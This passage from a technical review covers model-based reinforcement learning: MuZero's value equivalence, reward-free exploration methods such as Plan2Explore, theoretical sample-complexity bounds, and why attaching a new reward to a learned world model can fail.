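Here m is the number of independent policies the model must match and k is the number of independent functions. The corridor has six states, counting the rooms, and two actions. "Always left" and "always right" are two independent policies, so the bound is 6 × (12 − 2k). With six independent functions the bound is zero, so every transition in the model must be correct. The merged model fails much sooner, once 𝒱 contains a single function that gives the two rooms different numbers.

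More policies for task A would never supply such a function, because the merged model already gives all of them the right value. More generally, the 2021 paper shows that several properly value-equivalent models can remain even when Π contains every policy. The function has to come from another reward, such as task B's in the version with boxes, where the red room is worth 1 and the blue room −1. Training on many different rewards should therefore bring a value-equivalent model closer to the true environment, provided those rewards depend on different things.

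Standard MuZero training gives much weaker guarantees. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under a smoothness assumption, a simplified version of its loss bounds the proper value equivalence error only for the agent's current policy. They then trained MuZero to also match the value functions of its past policies, which gave a small but significant improvement on Atari. But those policies all pursued the same reward, so this change does little to prepare the model for a new one.

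### How accurate is the model away from familiar behavior?

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero achieves value equivalence in practice. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the returns each model predicted with the true ones. Predictions were very accurate over short horizons but got steadily worse as the horizon grew to the 5 or 10 steps used in training, even for the policy that had collected the training data.

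Jinke He and colleagues also tested the model on every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later.

To see how this affected planning, they removed the policy's influence on the search and replaced the learned value estimates with random simulated play. This "free search" worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The search did better when the policy guided it, partly because the policy kept it where the model was accurate.

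The reward stayed the same throughout these experiments, but the results suggest that swapping it would work poorly. A new reward will often call for actions that the old policy avoided, and the model is least accurate for those actions. The old policy would also have to stop guiding the search, which fails without that guidance. The three environments are small and deterministic, and He and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions to agents with additional losses.

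*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured how much MuZero depends on search at different stages. It used eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robot control, and scaled scores so that a random policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

| How the agent used tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
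| Looking only one step ahead in training, no search when acting | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning came from search during training, so by the end the policy and value networks had learned most of what planning could offer. Acrobot and Go were exceptions, where search in the final test mattered a lot. For most of the other tasks, swapping the reward would mean discarding the networks that hold most of the agent's skill.

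A better model wouldn't make up for this. When Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points. When they also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries actions without the policy's guidance, performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to unreliable value estimates for actions the policy rarely chose. After a reward swap, these estimates would be even less useful, because they would predict returns under the old reward.

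### New tasks for a robot arm

Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10 tasks (the ML-10 benchmark) or 45 tasks (ML-45) from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, then tested them on new ones. They compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent that had the same network design but no model or search, and with a version of MuZero that had an added image reconstruction loss. The table shows success rates.

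| | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10, training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| ML-10, new tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| ML-10, new tasks after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| ML-45, training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| ML-45, new tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| ML-45, new tasks after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

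Without further training, the agent had to attempt each new task with the policy, values and rewards it had learned from the old ones, so its low scores don't show what a new reward head could achieve. Fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of a reward swap either, since it updates the whole network over 10 million frames of the new tasks. Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents starting from scratch, but Anand and colleagues describe this as only weak positive transfer.

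They suggest several reasons: the training data covered mainly the old tasks, the old rewards shaped the latent state, the agent had to discover the new reward by exploring, and it could see only 15 frames of history. Reconstruction should help preserve information that the old rewards ignored, but it didn't speed up learning of the new tasks, which casts some doubt on whether the latent state was the main problem.

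Better prediction of the environment improved the agent when the reward stayed the same, but it was not enough to make the agent good at new tasks. On unseen levels of Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games, reconstruction raised MuZero's normalized score from 0.50 to 0.57. Training the model to predict its own future latent states raised it to 0.64.

### Between MuZero and Dreamer

EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 also do without a decoder, but they give the dynamics function a target that MuZero lacks. In simplified form, using MuZero's notation, the extra loss is

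$$\left\lVert g(s_t, a_t) - \text{sg}(h(o_{t+1})) \right\rVert^2$$

EfficientZero is essentially MuZero with an added loss that trains the predicted latent state to match the one the agent computes when the next observation arrives. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), which introduced EfficientZero, reports that removing this loss gives much poorer results on every game tested. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a later method in the same line, uses a language model to suggest actions at the start of each search, but its world model still learns from reward, value, policy and latent consistency.

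*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) introduced an agent of the same name for continuous control. The agent improves whole sequences of actions in the latent space instead of building a search tree. According to *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025), its latent state learns from future latent states, rewards and values. Hansen and colleagues also trained a single 317-million-parameter agent on 80 tasks, which gives the model many more value functions to match.

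| System | Next latent state | Observation | Reward | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EfficientZero | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In some versions | No |

The table shows which prediction errors shape each system's latent state. On this measure, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 fall between MuZero and Dreamer, but their extra loss doesn't rule out merging the red and blue rooms. Like Dreamer's dynamics loss, it is easy to satisfy when both rooms share a latent state. Dreamer's decoder, however, penalizes the merge because the rooms look different.

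An engineer can also keep the reward out of the world model's training. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses Dreamer-type models that explore without a task, and a detached reward predictor whose errors don't update the world model. Once the agent starts to practice a specific task, however, the new reward does train the shared model.

The practical importance of these differences is less clear. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compares TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 with LeWM, which learns without any reward and plans afterwards. The study measured how well each model's predicted latent states matched those it later computed from real observations. On an image-based task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, the match after ten steps was 29.6% for TD-MPC2, 63.8% for DreamerV3 and 96.7% for LeWM, but LeWM did poorly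 at the task itself. Across the study's three simple control tasks, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards despite inaccurate predictions.

However, TD-MPC2's latent states still contained the physical details. Separate networks could read velocities from them about as well as from the other two models' latent states, and in most conditions could read positions with little error. These are easy cases, because the reward depends on the same positions and velocities. Still, the results suggest that TD-MPC2's predictions could be a bigger obstacle to swapping the reward than missing information.

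In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) tested a change of reward directly, though on Dreamer-type models rather than MuZero. They trained the models in four small navigation environments and a version of Sokoban, then moved the goals without changing the dynamics. DreamerV3 went through the same relabelling and retraining as Plan2Explore, with a new continuation head as well. It failed in all five environments with its world model frozen, and succeeded only in the smallest when the world model could also change.

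Tamassia and colleagues' own model first predicts a few named properties from the latent state, such as the agent's coordinates, and then computes the reward from them with an explicit formula, so changing the task only requires changing the formula. When training included the true coordinates, the agent adapted in all five environments after training a new actor and critic in imagination. Tree search with the new formula and no further training solved 75.6% of the test problems, compared with 79.3% for the same search in a perfect simulator.

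DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in two of the environments, so its failures there are weak evidence about reward swaps. In the other three, it had a decoder and a good policy for the old goal but still couldn't adapt to the new one with its world model frozen. A lack of data about the new goal probably doesn't fully explain this, because a version of Tamassia and colleagues' model that never saw the true coordinates also had to learn its new reward from relabelled experience, and it adapted in four of the five environments.

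## How well does an agent perform when it explores first and gets its reward later?

On many simulated robot tasks, an agent that explores without a reward and gets one afterwards does nearly as well as an agent that had the reward from the start. It falls much further behind with some robots that are hard to control, and in games where each achievement depends on earlier ones. Exploring first can save effort overall if many tasks follow, but the exploration usually takes more effort than it saves on a single task.

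Researchers call this approach reward-free exploration. It addresses a problem with Dreamer and MuZero, which both collect data by pursuing the current reward. The standard example is Plan2Explore, which uses a Dreamer-type world model.

### Exploring where predictions disagree

During exploration, Plan2Explore replaces the task reward with an intrinsic reward, meaning one that the agent computes for itself. Sekar and colleagues start the agent off with a few random episodes. Their first algorithm then repeats four steps:

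1. Train the world model on all the stored experience.
2. Train an ensemble of five small networks on the same experience. Each takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next image, a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. Train an exploration actor and critic in imagination, using the ensemble's disagreement as the reward.
4. Run the exploration actor in the real environment and store what happens.

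The disagreement is the variance of the networks' predictions:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \mu_k(s,a) - \bar{\mu}(s,a) \right)^2$$

Here μ_k is the prediction of network k, the bar marks the average prediction, and K is 5. The networks start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so their predictions differ for situations missing from the data. As the agent collects data on a situation, the networks' predictions converge and the reward for going there shrinks.

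Suppose the embedding in the corridor is a single number that equals 1 in the red room, which the agent has never entered. The five networks might guess 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a disagreement of 0.085. That is enough to attract an agent that has already explored everything else. After a few visits, all five predict roughly 1 and the disagreement is close to 0. The agent now has data about the left end, which an agent pursuing task A would have stopped collecting.

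Now suppose cell 2 contains a lamp that is on or off at random, which the embedding records as 1 or 0. The best possible prediction is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 every time. An agent rewarded for prediction error could keep watching the lamp forever. Plan2Explore's networks would all settle on 0.5, so they would agree and the agent would no longer be rewarded for watching the lamp.

Training the exploration actor in imagination also lets the agent plan a route to places it expects to be new. Many earlier curiosity methods calculate novelty only after the agent arrives, when the place is already less new. Sekar and colleagues tested a version of their agent that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience. It scored 9 on running with a simulated cheetah, compared with 784 for the full agent, and 1 on swinging up a pendulum, compared with 793.

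### Disagreement and information gain

Disagreement is an approximation to expected information gain, an older idea from the statistics of experiment design. The agent doesn't know the correct parameters of the dynamics, w, and wants to take the action whose outcome would tell it most about them:

$$\text{gain}(s,a) = H(e' \mid s,a) - H(e' \mid s,a,w)$$

Here e′ is the next image embedding and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next embedding. The second is the uncertainty from noise, which would remain even if the agent knew the parameters. For a familiar lamp, both terms are one bit, so the agent learns nothing by looking at it again. For an unvisited room that always looks the same, the second term is zero, so the agent can remove all of its uncertainty by exploring.

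To get from this formula to the variance, Sekar and colleagues treat each of the five networks as an equally likely guess at w. Each network predicts a bell curve of fixed width, so the second term is constant and the agent only has to maximize the first. That term has no closed form, but it grows as the five curves move apart, so the researchers use the variance of the curves' centers instead.

Five networks are a crude substitute for every possible value of w. Because the width is fixed, the agent also looks for information about the average outcome, not about how much outcomes vary. If a surface's slipperiness varied unpredictably, the agent would have no reason to keep investigating it once it had learned the average slipperiness.

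### Attaching the reward afterwards

The second algorithm, the relabel-and-retrain procedure, gives the finished world model a new reward head, actor and critic. The few-shot version then runs the new actor in the environment, adds the resulting episodes to the store, and repeats the procedure.

In the zero-shot version, the world model passes all three tests for being task-agnostic because it finished training before there was a task. In the few-shot version, it is less independent of the task because the agent collects the new episodes while pursuing that task.

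Relabelling only works if someone can calculate the reward from stored experience. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) point out that in many tasks the agent finds out about a reward only by reaching the goal. For example, if a delivery robot learns it has succeeded when a customer accepts a parcel, it can't work out the right door from old recordings of empty streets. The robot has to search for the door, and the zero-shot procedure can't help until the robot has found it.

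### What ignorance of the task costs in theory

Theorists have calculated how much extra exploration an agent needs if it doesn't know its reward. They assume an environment that has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and is small enough to represent in a table. The agent explores for some number of episodes and then receives a reward function. Without exploring further, it has to produce a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

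*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) considers the most demanding version, in which the agent must be ready for any number of reward functions, even ones that an adversary designs after the exploration. For each state and time step, the algorithm sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and uses a standard learning method to find policies that reach it. It then collects data by running policies chosen at random from those it found, estimates the transition table, and uses the table to plan for any reward it is given.

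The agent can't learn much about a state it almost never reaches, but Jin and colleagues showed that it doesn't have to. If even the best policy for reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, what happens in that state hardly affects the expected return for any reward.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs at most

$$\frac{H^5 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and they proved that no algorithm can always manage with fewer than about H²S²A/ε². For a single reward known in advance, the corresponding figure is H²SA/ε². Being ready for every possible reward therefore multiplies the cost by S, the number of states.

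The extra factor makes sense because the agent has more to estimate when the reward could be anything. For a single reward, it needs only one number for each state and action, the average value of the next state. For an arbitrary reward, it needs the probability of each of the S possible next states, because a later reward might make any of them matter.

Most engineers don't need an agent that is ready for every possible reward. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that has to be ready for N tasks. Their algorithm, UCBZero, counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and gives itself a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. It always chooses the action that it expects to lead to the largest total bonus. The number of episodes it needs is at most about

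$$\frac{\log(N)\, H^5 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The factor of S is gone, and the logarithm grows very slowly. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable in their setting, where the agent never sees the reward functions, only noisy samples of the rewards for the steps it has stored. More tasks mean more chances for a misleading sample, so the agent needs more data to get every task right, and no finite amount of exploration is enough for infinitely many tasks.

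UCBZero doesn't learn a model in either phase. Zhang and colleagues showed that its data could also be used to build an accurate transition table, and that other methods of learning from stored data could use it equally well. In this theory, the benefit of exploring first comes from how thoroughly the data covers the environment, and a world model is one of several ways to use that data.

### An example with 1,000 states and 100 tasks

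The table compares the leading factors in the bounds for an environment with 1,000 states and an agent that will later receive 100 tasks, with everything else equal.

| What the agent prepares for | Leading factor | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| One task, with the reward known in advance | SA | 1 |
| 100 tasks, exploring again for each | 100 × SA | 100 |
| 100 tasks, exploring once | log(100) × SA | 4.6 |
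| Any reward at all | S²A | 1,000 |

Exploring once for 100 tasks takes about 1/22 of the data needed to explore separately for each task, and about 1/217 of the data needed to prepare for every possible reward. UCBZero's bound stays below the bound for preparing for every possible reward until the number of tasks reaches e¹⁰⁰⁰.

The figure of 4.6 is too high, because the full bound adds log N to another logarithm that is already present for a single task. With 10 actions, episodes of 10 steps, an allowed error of a tenth of the maximum return and a 5% chance of failure, that other logarithm is about 39. Going from one task to 100 therefore raises the total from about 39 to about 44, or roughly 12%.

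With these numbers, and ignoring a constant factor, the bound comes to about 44 billion episodes for an environment with only 1,000 states. The theory is useful for comparing how many episodes different approaches need, but not for deciding how many to run.

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) later improved these results. Its algorithm needs about H³SA/ε² episodes when ε is small enough and the rewards are a limited number of functions fixed without looking at the data. Up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee fewer, even if it knows the reward from the start. For arbitrary rewards, the paper's bound still has a factor of S².

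So in the worst case, an agent is at almost no disadvantage if it doesn't know which of a moderate number of tasks is coming. In easier cases, an agent that knows its reward can do better, because a helpful reward can lead it straight to the part of the environment that matters, while an agent without one has to explore the rest as well.

### Plan2Explore's scores

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, where the agent saw only camera images and the maximum score was about 1,000. The agent explored for 3.5 million steps without a reward. They compared it with a Dreamer agent that received the task reward throughout its 3.5 million steps, and with a world model trained on random actions. The table shows the average scores and the scores for some individual tasks.

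| Task | Plan2Explore, zero-shot | Random actions, zero-shot | Dreamer, trained with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 342 | 695 |
| Cheetah Run | 784 | 1 | 889 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 12 | 337 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 793 | 17 | 829 |
| Cartpole Balance | 951 | 963 | 970 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 130 | 921 |

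On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score. The claim in the paper's summary that it "almost matches" Dreamer is fair for some tasks but not others. On Quadruped Walk, it reached only 20% of Dreamer's score and was barely better than random actions. It beat Dreamer on two tasks, Hopper Hop and Finger Spin.

The average also overstates how well Plan2Explore explores, because some tasks hardly require exploration. For example, an agent can learn to balance a pole that starts upright from random actions alone. Plan2Explore closed about 63% of the gap between the random-action average and Dreamer's. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four tasks, including all three that involve turning an object with a robot finger.

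Disagreement scored higher on average than simpler curiosity, but not on every task. Sekar and colleagues adapted an older method that rewards prediction error, and it averaged 489. It beat Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks, including Quadruped Walk, where it scored 368. With only three runs per experiment, some of these differences may be due to chance.

In another respect, the comparison is unfair to Plan2Explore. Dreamer used 3.5 million steps for each task, while one exploration run can in principle serve every task that uses the same body. Dreamer would need 14 million steps for four cheetah tasks.

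Sekar and colleagues don't explain the failure on the quadruped. One plausible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that a four-legged body can fall, roll and flail in a huge number of ways that are all new to the ensemble, and steady walking is only a small fraction of the possible movements. A reward for walking would lead the agent toward that fraction.

### What a little practice adds

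In the few-shot test, the agent explored for a million steps, then practised each task for 150,000 steps, or 150 episodes. It averaged 644 over eight tasks, which is 92% of the 700 averaged by a Dreamer agent that had the reward for all 1.15 million steps.

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's performance without practice and 92% with it, but the second figure leaves out 12 tasks, including both quadruped tasks. On the remaining eight, Plan2Explore already averaged 637 zero-shot to Dreamer's 702, or 91%, so most of the apparent gain comes from the change in tasks. Practice did greatly reduce the exploration needed, as the agent did as well after 1.15 million steps as it had after 3.5 million without practice. It remains unknown whether 150 episodes of practice would fix the agent's poor performance on the quadruped tasks.

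Practice helped much less when the earlier data was poor. An agent that took random actions for the first million steps averaged 155 after the same 150 episodes.

### The cheetah test again

In the cheetah test, Plan2Explore's model worked for running backward and flipping, while the model of a Dreamer agent trained to run forward did not. The reward for running backward was proportional to backward speed, up to 10 meters per second, and the reward for flipping in either direction was proportional to rotation speed, up to 5 radians per second.

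Dreamer's model failed even at running backward, which uses the same joints and physics as running forward. Plan2Explore's versatility came with a somewhat lower score for running forward, 784 compared with Dreamer's 889.

The new rewards are almost ideal for relabelling. They depend only on how the body is moving, apply to any recorded step, and give partial reward for partial success. An agent that tumbles around at random speeds will collect examples of nearly every reward value. Rewards for rare events, such as reaching a particular place, would be a harder test.

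### Does the agent need its exploration policy as well?

Plan2Explore discards its exploration actor once the task arrives. Other researchers have kept the actor and fine-tuned it on the new task. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that usually takes this approach, training the agent first without a task reward and then fine-tuning it on each task. It compares eight exploration methods on 12 control tasks, with either camera images or direct readings of the body's state. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) tested world models on the image version, comparing seven exploration rewards in DreamerV2.

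A good score after fine-tuning might come from the world model, the policy or both. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) separated these effects in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* by removing parts of what the agent had learned. They used Crafter, RoboDesk (a simulated robot desk) and Meta-World, where Anand and colleagues had found only weak transfer from training on other tasks. Agents with a model transferred better than otherwise similar agents without one, and both the learned dynamics and the exploration policy contributed.

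The policy should matter most when relabelling is impossible, because the agent then has to search for its reward. Pratticò and colleagues found that several exploration methods produced policies that were poor at this search, even when the methods had collected good data. A method that rewards novelty keeps the agent in one room until the room is familiar, then sends it to the next. The stored data may therefore cover the whole building while the final policy spends nearly all its time in one part of it.

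Pratticò and colleagues' own method, ROVER, trains a single policy to spread its time evenly over all the states it can reach. In a maze and a row of connected rooms, rerunning ROVER's final policy visited every state in about a tenth of the steps that exploring from scratch had required. Both are small grid worlds with four actions, and the researchers present them as a way to study the method, not as evidence that it scales.

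### Exploring many environments

So far the agent has explored a single environment. A robot that will work in many different buildings also has to choose which ones to practise in. Without a task, it can't choose them by how badly it performs. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) proved that a policy trained in the world model will be close to optimal for any later reward if the model's error is small in every environment when measured under a policy that seeks out errors. The proof assumes that the latent state retains everything relevant and that training in imagination finds the best policy in the model.

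Their algorithm, WAKER, therefore spends most of its time in the environments where the model seems least accurate. After each batch of imagined trajectories, it uses ensemble disagreement to update its estimate of the model's error in each environment. It usually favors environments with high estimates for the next episode, but one time in five it picks at random so that it doesn't neglect any.

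Rigter and colleagues tested policies in 100 randomly chosen environments and averaged the 10 worst results, since the aim was to avoid failures. The first two columns of results below are for exploration with Plan2Explore, and the last is for exploration with random actions.

| Task | WAKER | Random environments | Random environments and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting colored blocks | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
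| Walking on rough ground | 818 | 749 | 224 |
| Flipping on rough ground | 955 | 936 | 850 |
| Hopping on rough ground | 342 | 279 | 10 |

How the agent chose its actions mattered more than how it chose its environments. Random actions were nearly good enough for flipping, since a falling body flips almost by accident, but the model learned very little about hopping or sorting from them. Choosing environments well improved performance further, especially for sorting blocks.

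Training only in the most complex environment worked badly, with a score of 0.24 for sorting. Rigter and colleagues also tried favoring environments where the error was falling fastest, which is close to what Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. This beat choosing environments at random but did slightly worse overall than favoring the ones with the largest error.

WAKER's models also gave better results in conditions outside the training range. The average score across the block tasks was 0.53 when the sorting arena contained one more block than in training, compared with 0.33 when training environments were chosen at random. The walking robot averaged 660 on steeper ground than any in training, compared with 603 for random choice.

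### Comparing 24 exploration rewards

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, carried out a much larger comparison. They tested 24 intrinsic rewards from three families:

- Curiosity methods, such as Plan2Explore's disagreement, reward the agent for finding places where its predictions are wrong, uncertain or improving.
- Entropy methods reward it for visiting situations that are rare in its past experience.
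- Competency methods reward it for producing outcomes that it can reliably tell apart, for example by learning 50 skills that each lead somewhere recognizably different.

All the agents used the same DreamerV3 framework. During exploration, no error signal from the intrinsic or task reward reached the world model, so the intrinsic rewards could affect the model only through the data they led the agent to collect. This gives a cleaner test of exploration than the cheetah experiment, where the two models differed in training signal as well as data.

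In 25 control tasks where the agent received joint readings instead of images, many of the methods needed only a million exploration steps to match a Dreamer agent trained on the task reward. In Craftax Classic, a faster version of Crafter that the agent sees through images, the best method reached 51% of the supervised agent's score after 5 million steps. Many entropy and competency methods that had worked on the control tasks did no better than random actions in Craftax Classic.

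Keller and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of Craftax, where an agent has to gather materials and make tools in a particular order. An explorer equally interested in everything may seldom complete the early steps, and its data will then contain little about the later ones. Learning from images probably doesn't explain the difference alone, because when they had a simulated walking robot learn from camera images, exploration still produced models about as useful as those of supervised agents.

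The same kind of gap appeared in a simulated kitchen. After exploration, one method opened the microwave every time. No method opened the hinged cabinet, and only one used the bottom burner, succeeding in 20% of attempts.

Curiosity-based methods were the strongest group overall, and elaborate methods were often no better than simple ones. The table shows how much several methods improved results, compared with learning from scratch, when the agent later practised a task. The figures are percentages of the supervised score, averaged over nine combinations of task, input and type of world model.

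| Method | What it rewards | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Curiosity | Error in predicting the next latent state | 17.7% |
| ICM | The same, with specially learned features | 12.8% |
| Disagreement | Variance of an ensemble, as in Plan2Explore | 19.8% |
| CIG | A more elaborate estimate of information gain | 10.7% |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | 20.1% |
| Never Give Up | RND combined with novelty within the current episode | 23.8% |
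| Proto-RL | Distance from past experience, in learned features | 25.8% |

Plan2Explore's 2020 reward still compares well with newer ones. Proto-RL has the highest gain in this list even though it belongs to the entropy family, so the ranking of families is only a rough guide to individual methods.

The best type of world model depended on the input. When the agent learned from images and had to use a new reward immediately, models that reconstruct images, as DreamerV3 does, usually did best. When the agent learned from joint readings, R2-Dreamer's decoder-free model also transferred well. These results fit the idea that reconstruction helps by keeping visual details that a later reward might depend on, but the models also differ in other ways.

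### Adapting to Craftax

Results on Craftax look more encouraging if the agent can practise with the task reward. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience, replaced the reward head, actor and critic with new ones, and gave the agent 500,000 steps of practice. After exploring with Never Give Up, the agent scored 15.8. An agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of practice and needed about 3.1 million steps, roughly six times as many, to reach 15.8.

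This figure doesn't include the 5 million steps of exploration. In total, the agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that ordinary training reached in 3.1 million. If each later task saved the same 2.6 million steps, exploring first would take fewer total steps once there were two tasks. This is an extrapolation, because Keller and colleagues measured only one task in Craftax, and they describe their efficiency figures as rough estimates.

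They also trained the new actor in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before it started to practise. For the walking robot with camera images, more training improved performance both immediately and after practice. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the immediate score but lowered the score after practice. With 500,000 updates, the immediate score stopped improving and the score after practice fell much further.

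The longest setting isn't fully comparable with the others because its actors had been training throughout exploration, while the world model was still changing. The 5,000-update and 50,000-update settings both used new actors and a frozen model, so this difference doesn't explain the decline between them.

Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar situations accurately but was poor at predicting the steps needed for further progress. An actor that trains for a long time in such a model becomes very good at the part of the game the model predicts well, and favors that part more strongly. When practice begins, the actor keeps returning there, so it collects little of the data that would correct the model.

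## What goes wrong when a new reward is attached to an old model?

A reward swap can fail even if the new reward function is exactly what the engineer wants. The latent state may lack information that the new reward depends on, or the training data may not cover the situations the new task leads to. The new reward head may predict the wrong rewards for the states the new actor visits. The actor may also learn to exploit errors in the model, so that it performs badly in the real environment despite doing well in imagined rollouts.

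All four problems can happen in the corridor. Suppose an agent trained on task A, where both rooms are worth 1, has to switch to task B, where the red room is worth 1 and the blue room is worth −1.

| Failure | In the corridor | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The model uses one latent state for both rooms | Retraining the model to tell the rooms apart |
| Missing experience | The agent never moved left from cell 1, so the model has to guess where that leads | Exploring the left end |
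| Wrong reward head | The data contains a single visit to the red room, with the wrong reward label | Better labels for the red room |
| Exploited error | The model predicts that moving right from cell 4 leads to the red room | Correcting that prediction |

The last row shows how swapping the reward can make a harmless error harmful. Under task A, mistaking one room for the other doesn't lower the return. Under task B, an actor in cell 3 expects a return of 0.9 for walking right and 0.81 for walking left, so it walks right, enters the blue room and gets −0.9.

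When MuZero merges states, information can go missing. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) developed a test that helps separate this problem from prediction errors. They trained a small network to read physical quantities, such as positions, from the latent states of real observations. Then they froze the network and applied it to predicted latent states. Any error on the real observations existed before the model made a prediction. In a simulated cube-moving task, that error accounted for 99.7% of the total, so either the latent state lacked the information or the network couldn't extract it. A new reward head would have the same difficulty.

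### How reward and dynamics errors add up

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved a limit on how far a policy's predicted return can be from its real return:

$$\left| J - \hat{J} \right| \leq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left( \varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{\gamma (1 + L_\pi) L_r}{1-\kappa}\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \right), \qquad \kappa = \gamma (1 + L_\pi) L_f$$

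Here J is the return in the real environment and Ĵ is the return under the learned dynamics and reward head. ε_rew is the reward head's largest error over all states and actions, and ε_dyn is the largest error in predicting the next state.

The three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change for a given change in its input. The policy constant, L_π, limits how much the action changes with the state. The reward constant, L_r, and the dynamics constant, L_f, limit how much the reward and the next state, respectively, change with the state and action.

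The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error can recur at every step, with later steps counting for less. The effect of the dynamics error is more complicated because a wrong state also leads the policy to choose a different action, and both affect the next state. κ measures how much of an error carries over from one step to the next after discounting, and the bound applies only if κ is below 1.

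For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a dynamics constant of 0.8, a policy constant of 0.2 and a reward constant of 1, the bound multiplies the reward error by 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The carry-over is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.864, so the bound multiplies the dynamics error by 1.08/(0.1 × 0.136), or about 79. If both errors are 0.01, the predicted return could be wrong by up to 0.89, of which about 0.79 comes from the dynamics error.

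Attaching a new reward head introduces new reward error, while the dynamics error carries over from the old model. The effect of that dynamics error can still change, because the new reward and policy have their own constants. A reward constant of 2 raises the multiplier from 79 to 159. Separately, raising the policy constant from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the multiplier from 79 to 183, and above about 0.39 the bound no longer applies. A model that was accurate enough for the old task may therefore be too inaccurate for the new one.

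These multipliers describe the worst case. Timor and colleagues tested the bound in 525 configurations of simple simulated environments, and it held in all of them. It was loose by a median factor of about 65, though almost exact in a few.

In an experiment with networks that learned randomly generated dynamics and reward functions, ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89% and the dynamics error by only about 22%. The figures depend on the networks and the environment, but a reward should usually be easier to learn than a whole next state because it is a single number. This makes reward swaps easier, provided someone can supply reward labels for the situations that matter.

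### When the reward head is wrong

Random errors in the reward matter much less than a consistent bias. Timor and colleagues showed that if the random errors average to zero, a standard method of training a policy still moves it in the right direction on average. Collecting more trajectories reduces the remaining noise but not the bias.

A learned reward head normally gives the same output every time it receives the same latent state, so random mistakes in its training labels can become a fixed bias. If the head always overrates one room by 0.5, imagining more visits to that room won't correct the error.

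The reward head also receives different inputs during planning than during training. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a Dreamer-type model on 872 episodes in which people piloted a simulated lunar lander. During training, the head received latent states that the model had already corrected using the resulting observation. During planning there is no such observation, so the head has to score the model's uncorrected predictions, and it can make mistakes on these even if it is accurate on every stored episode.

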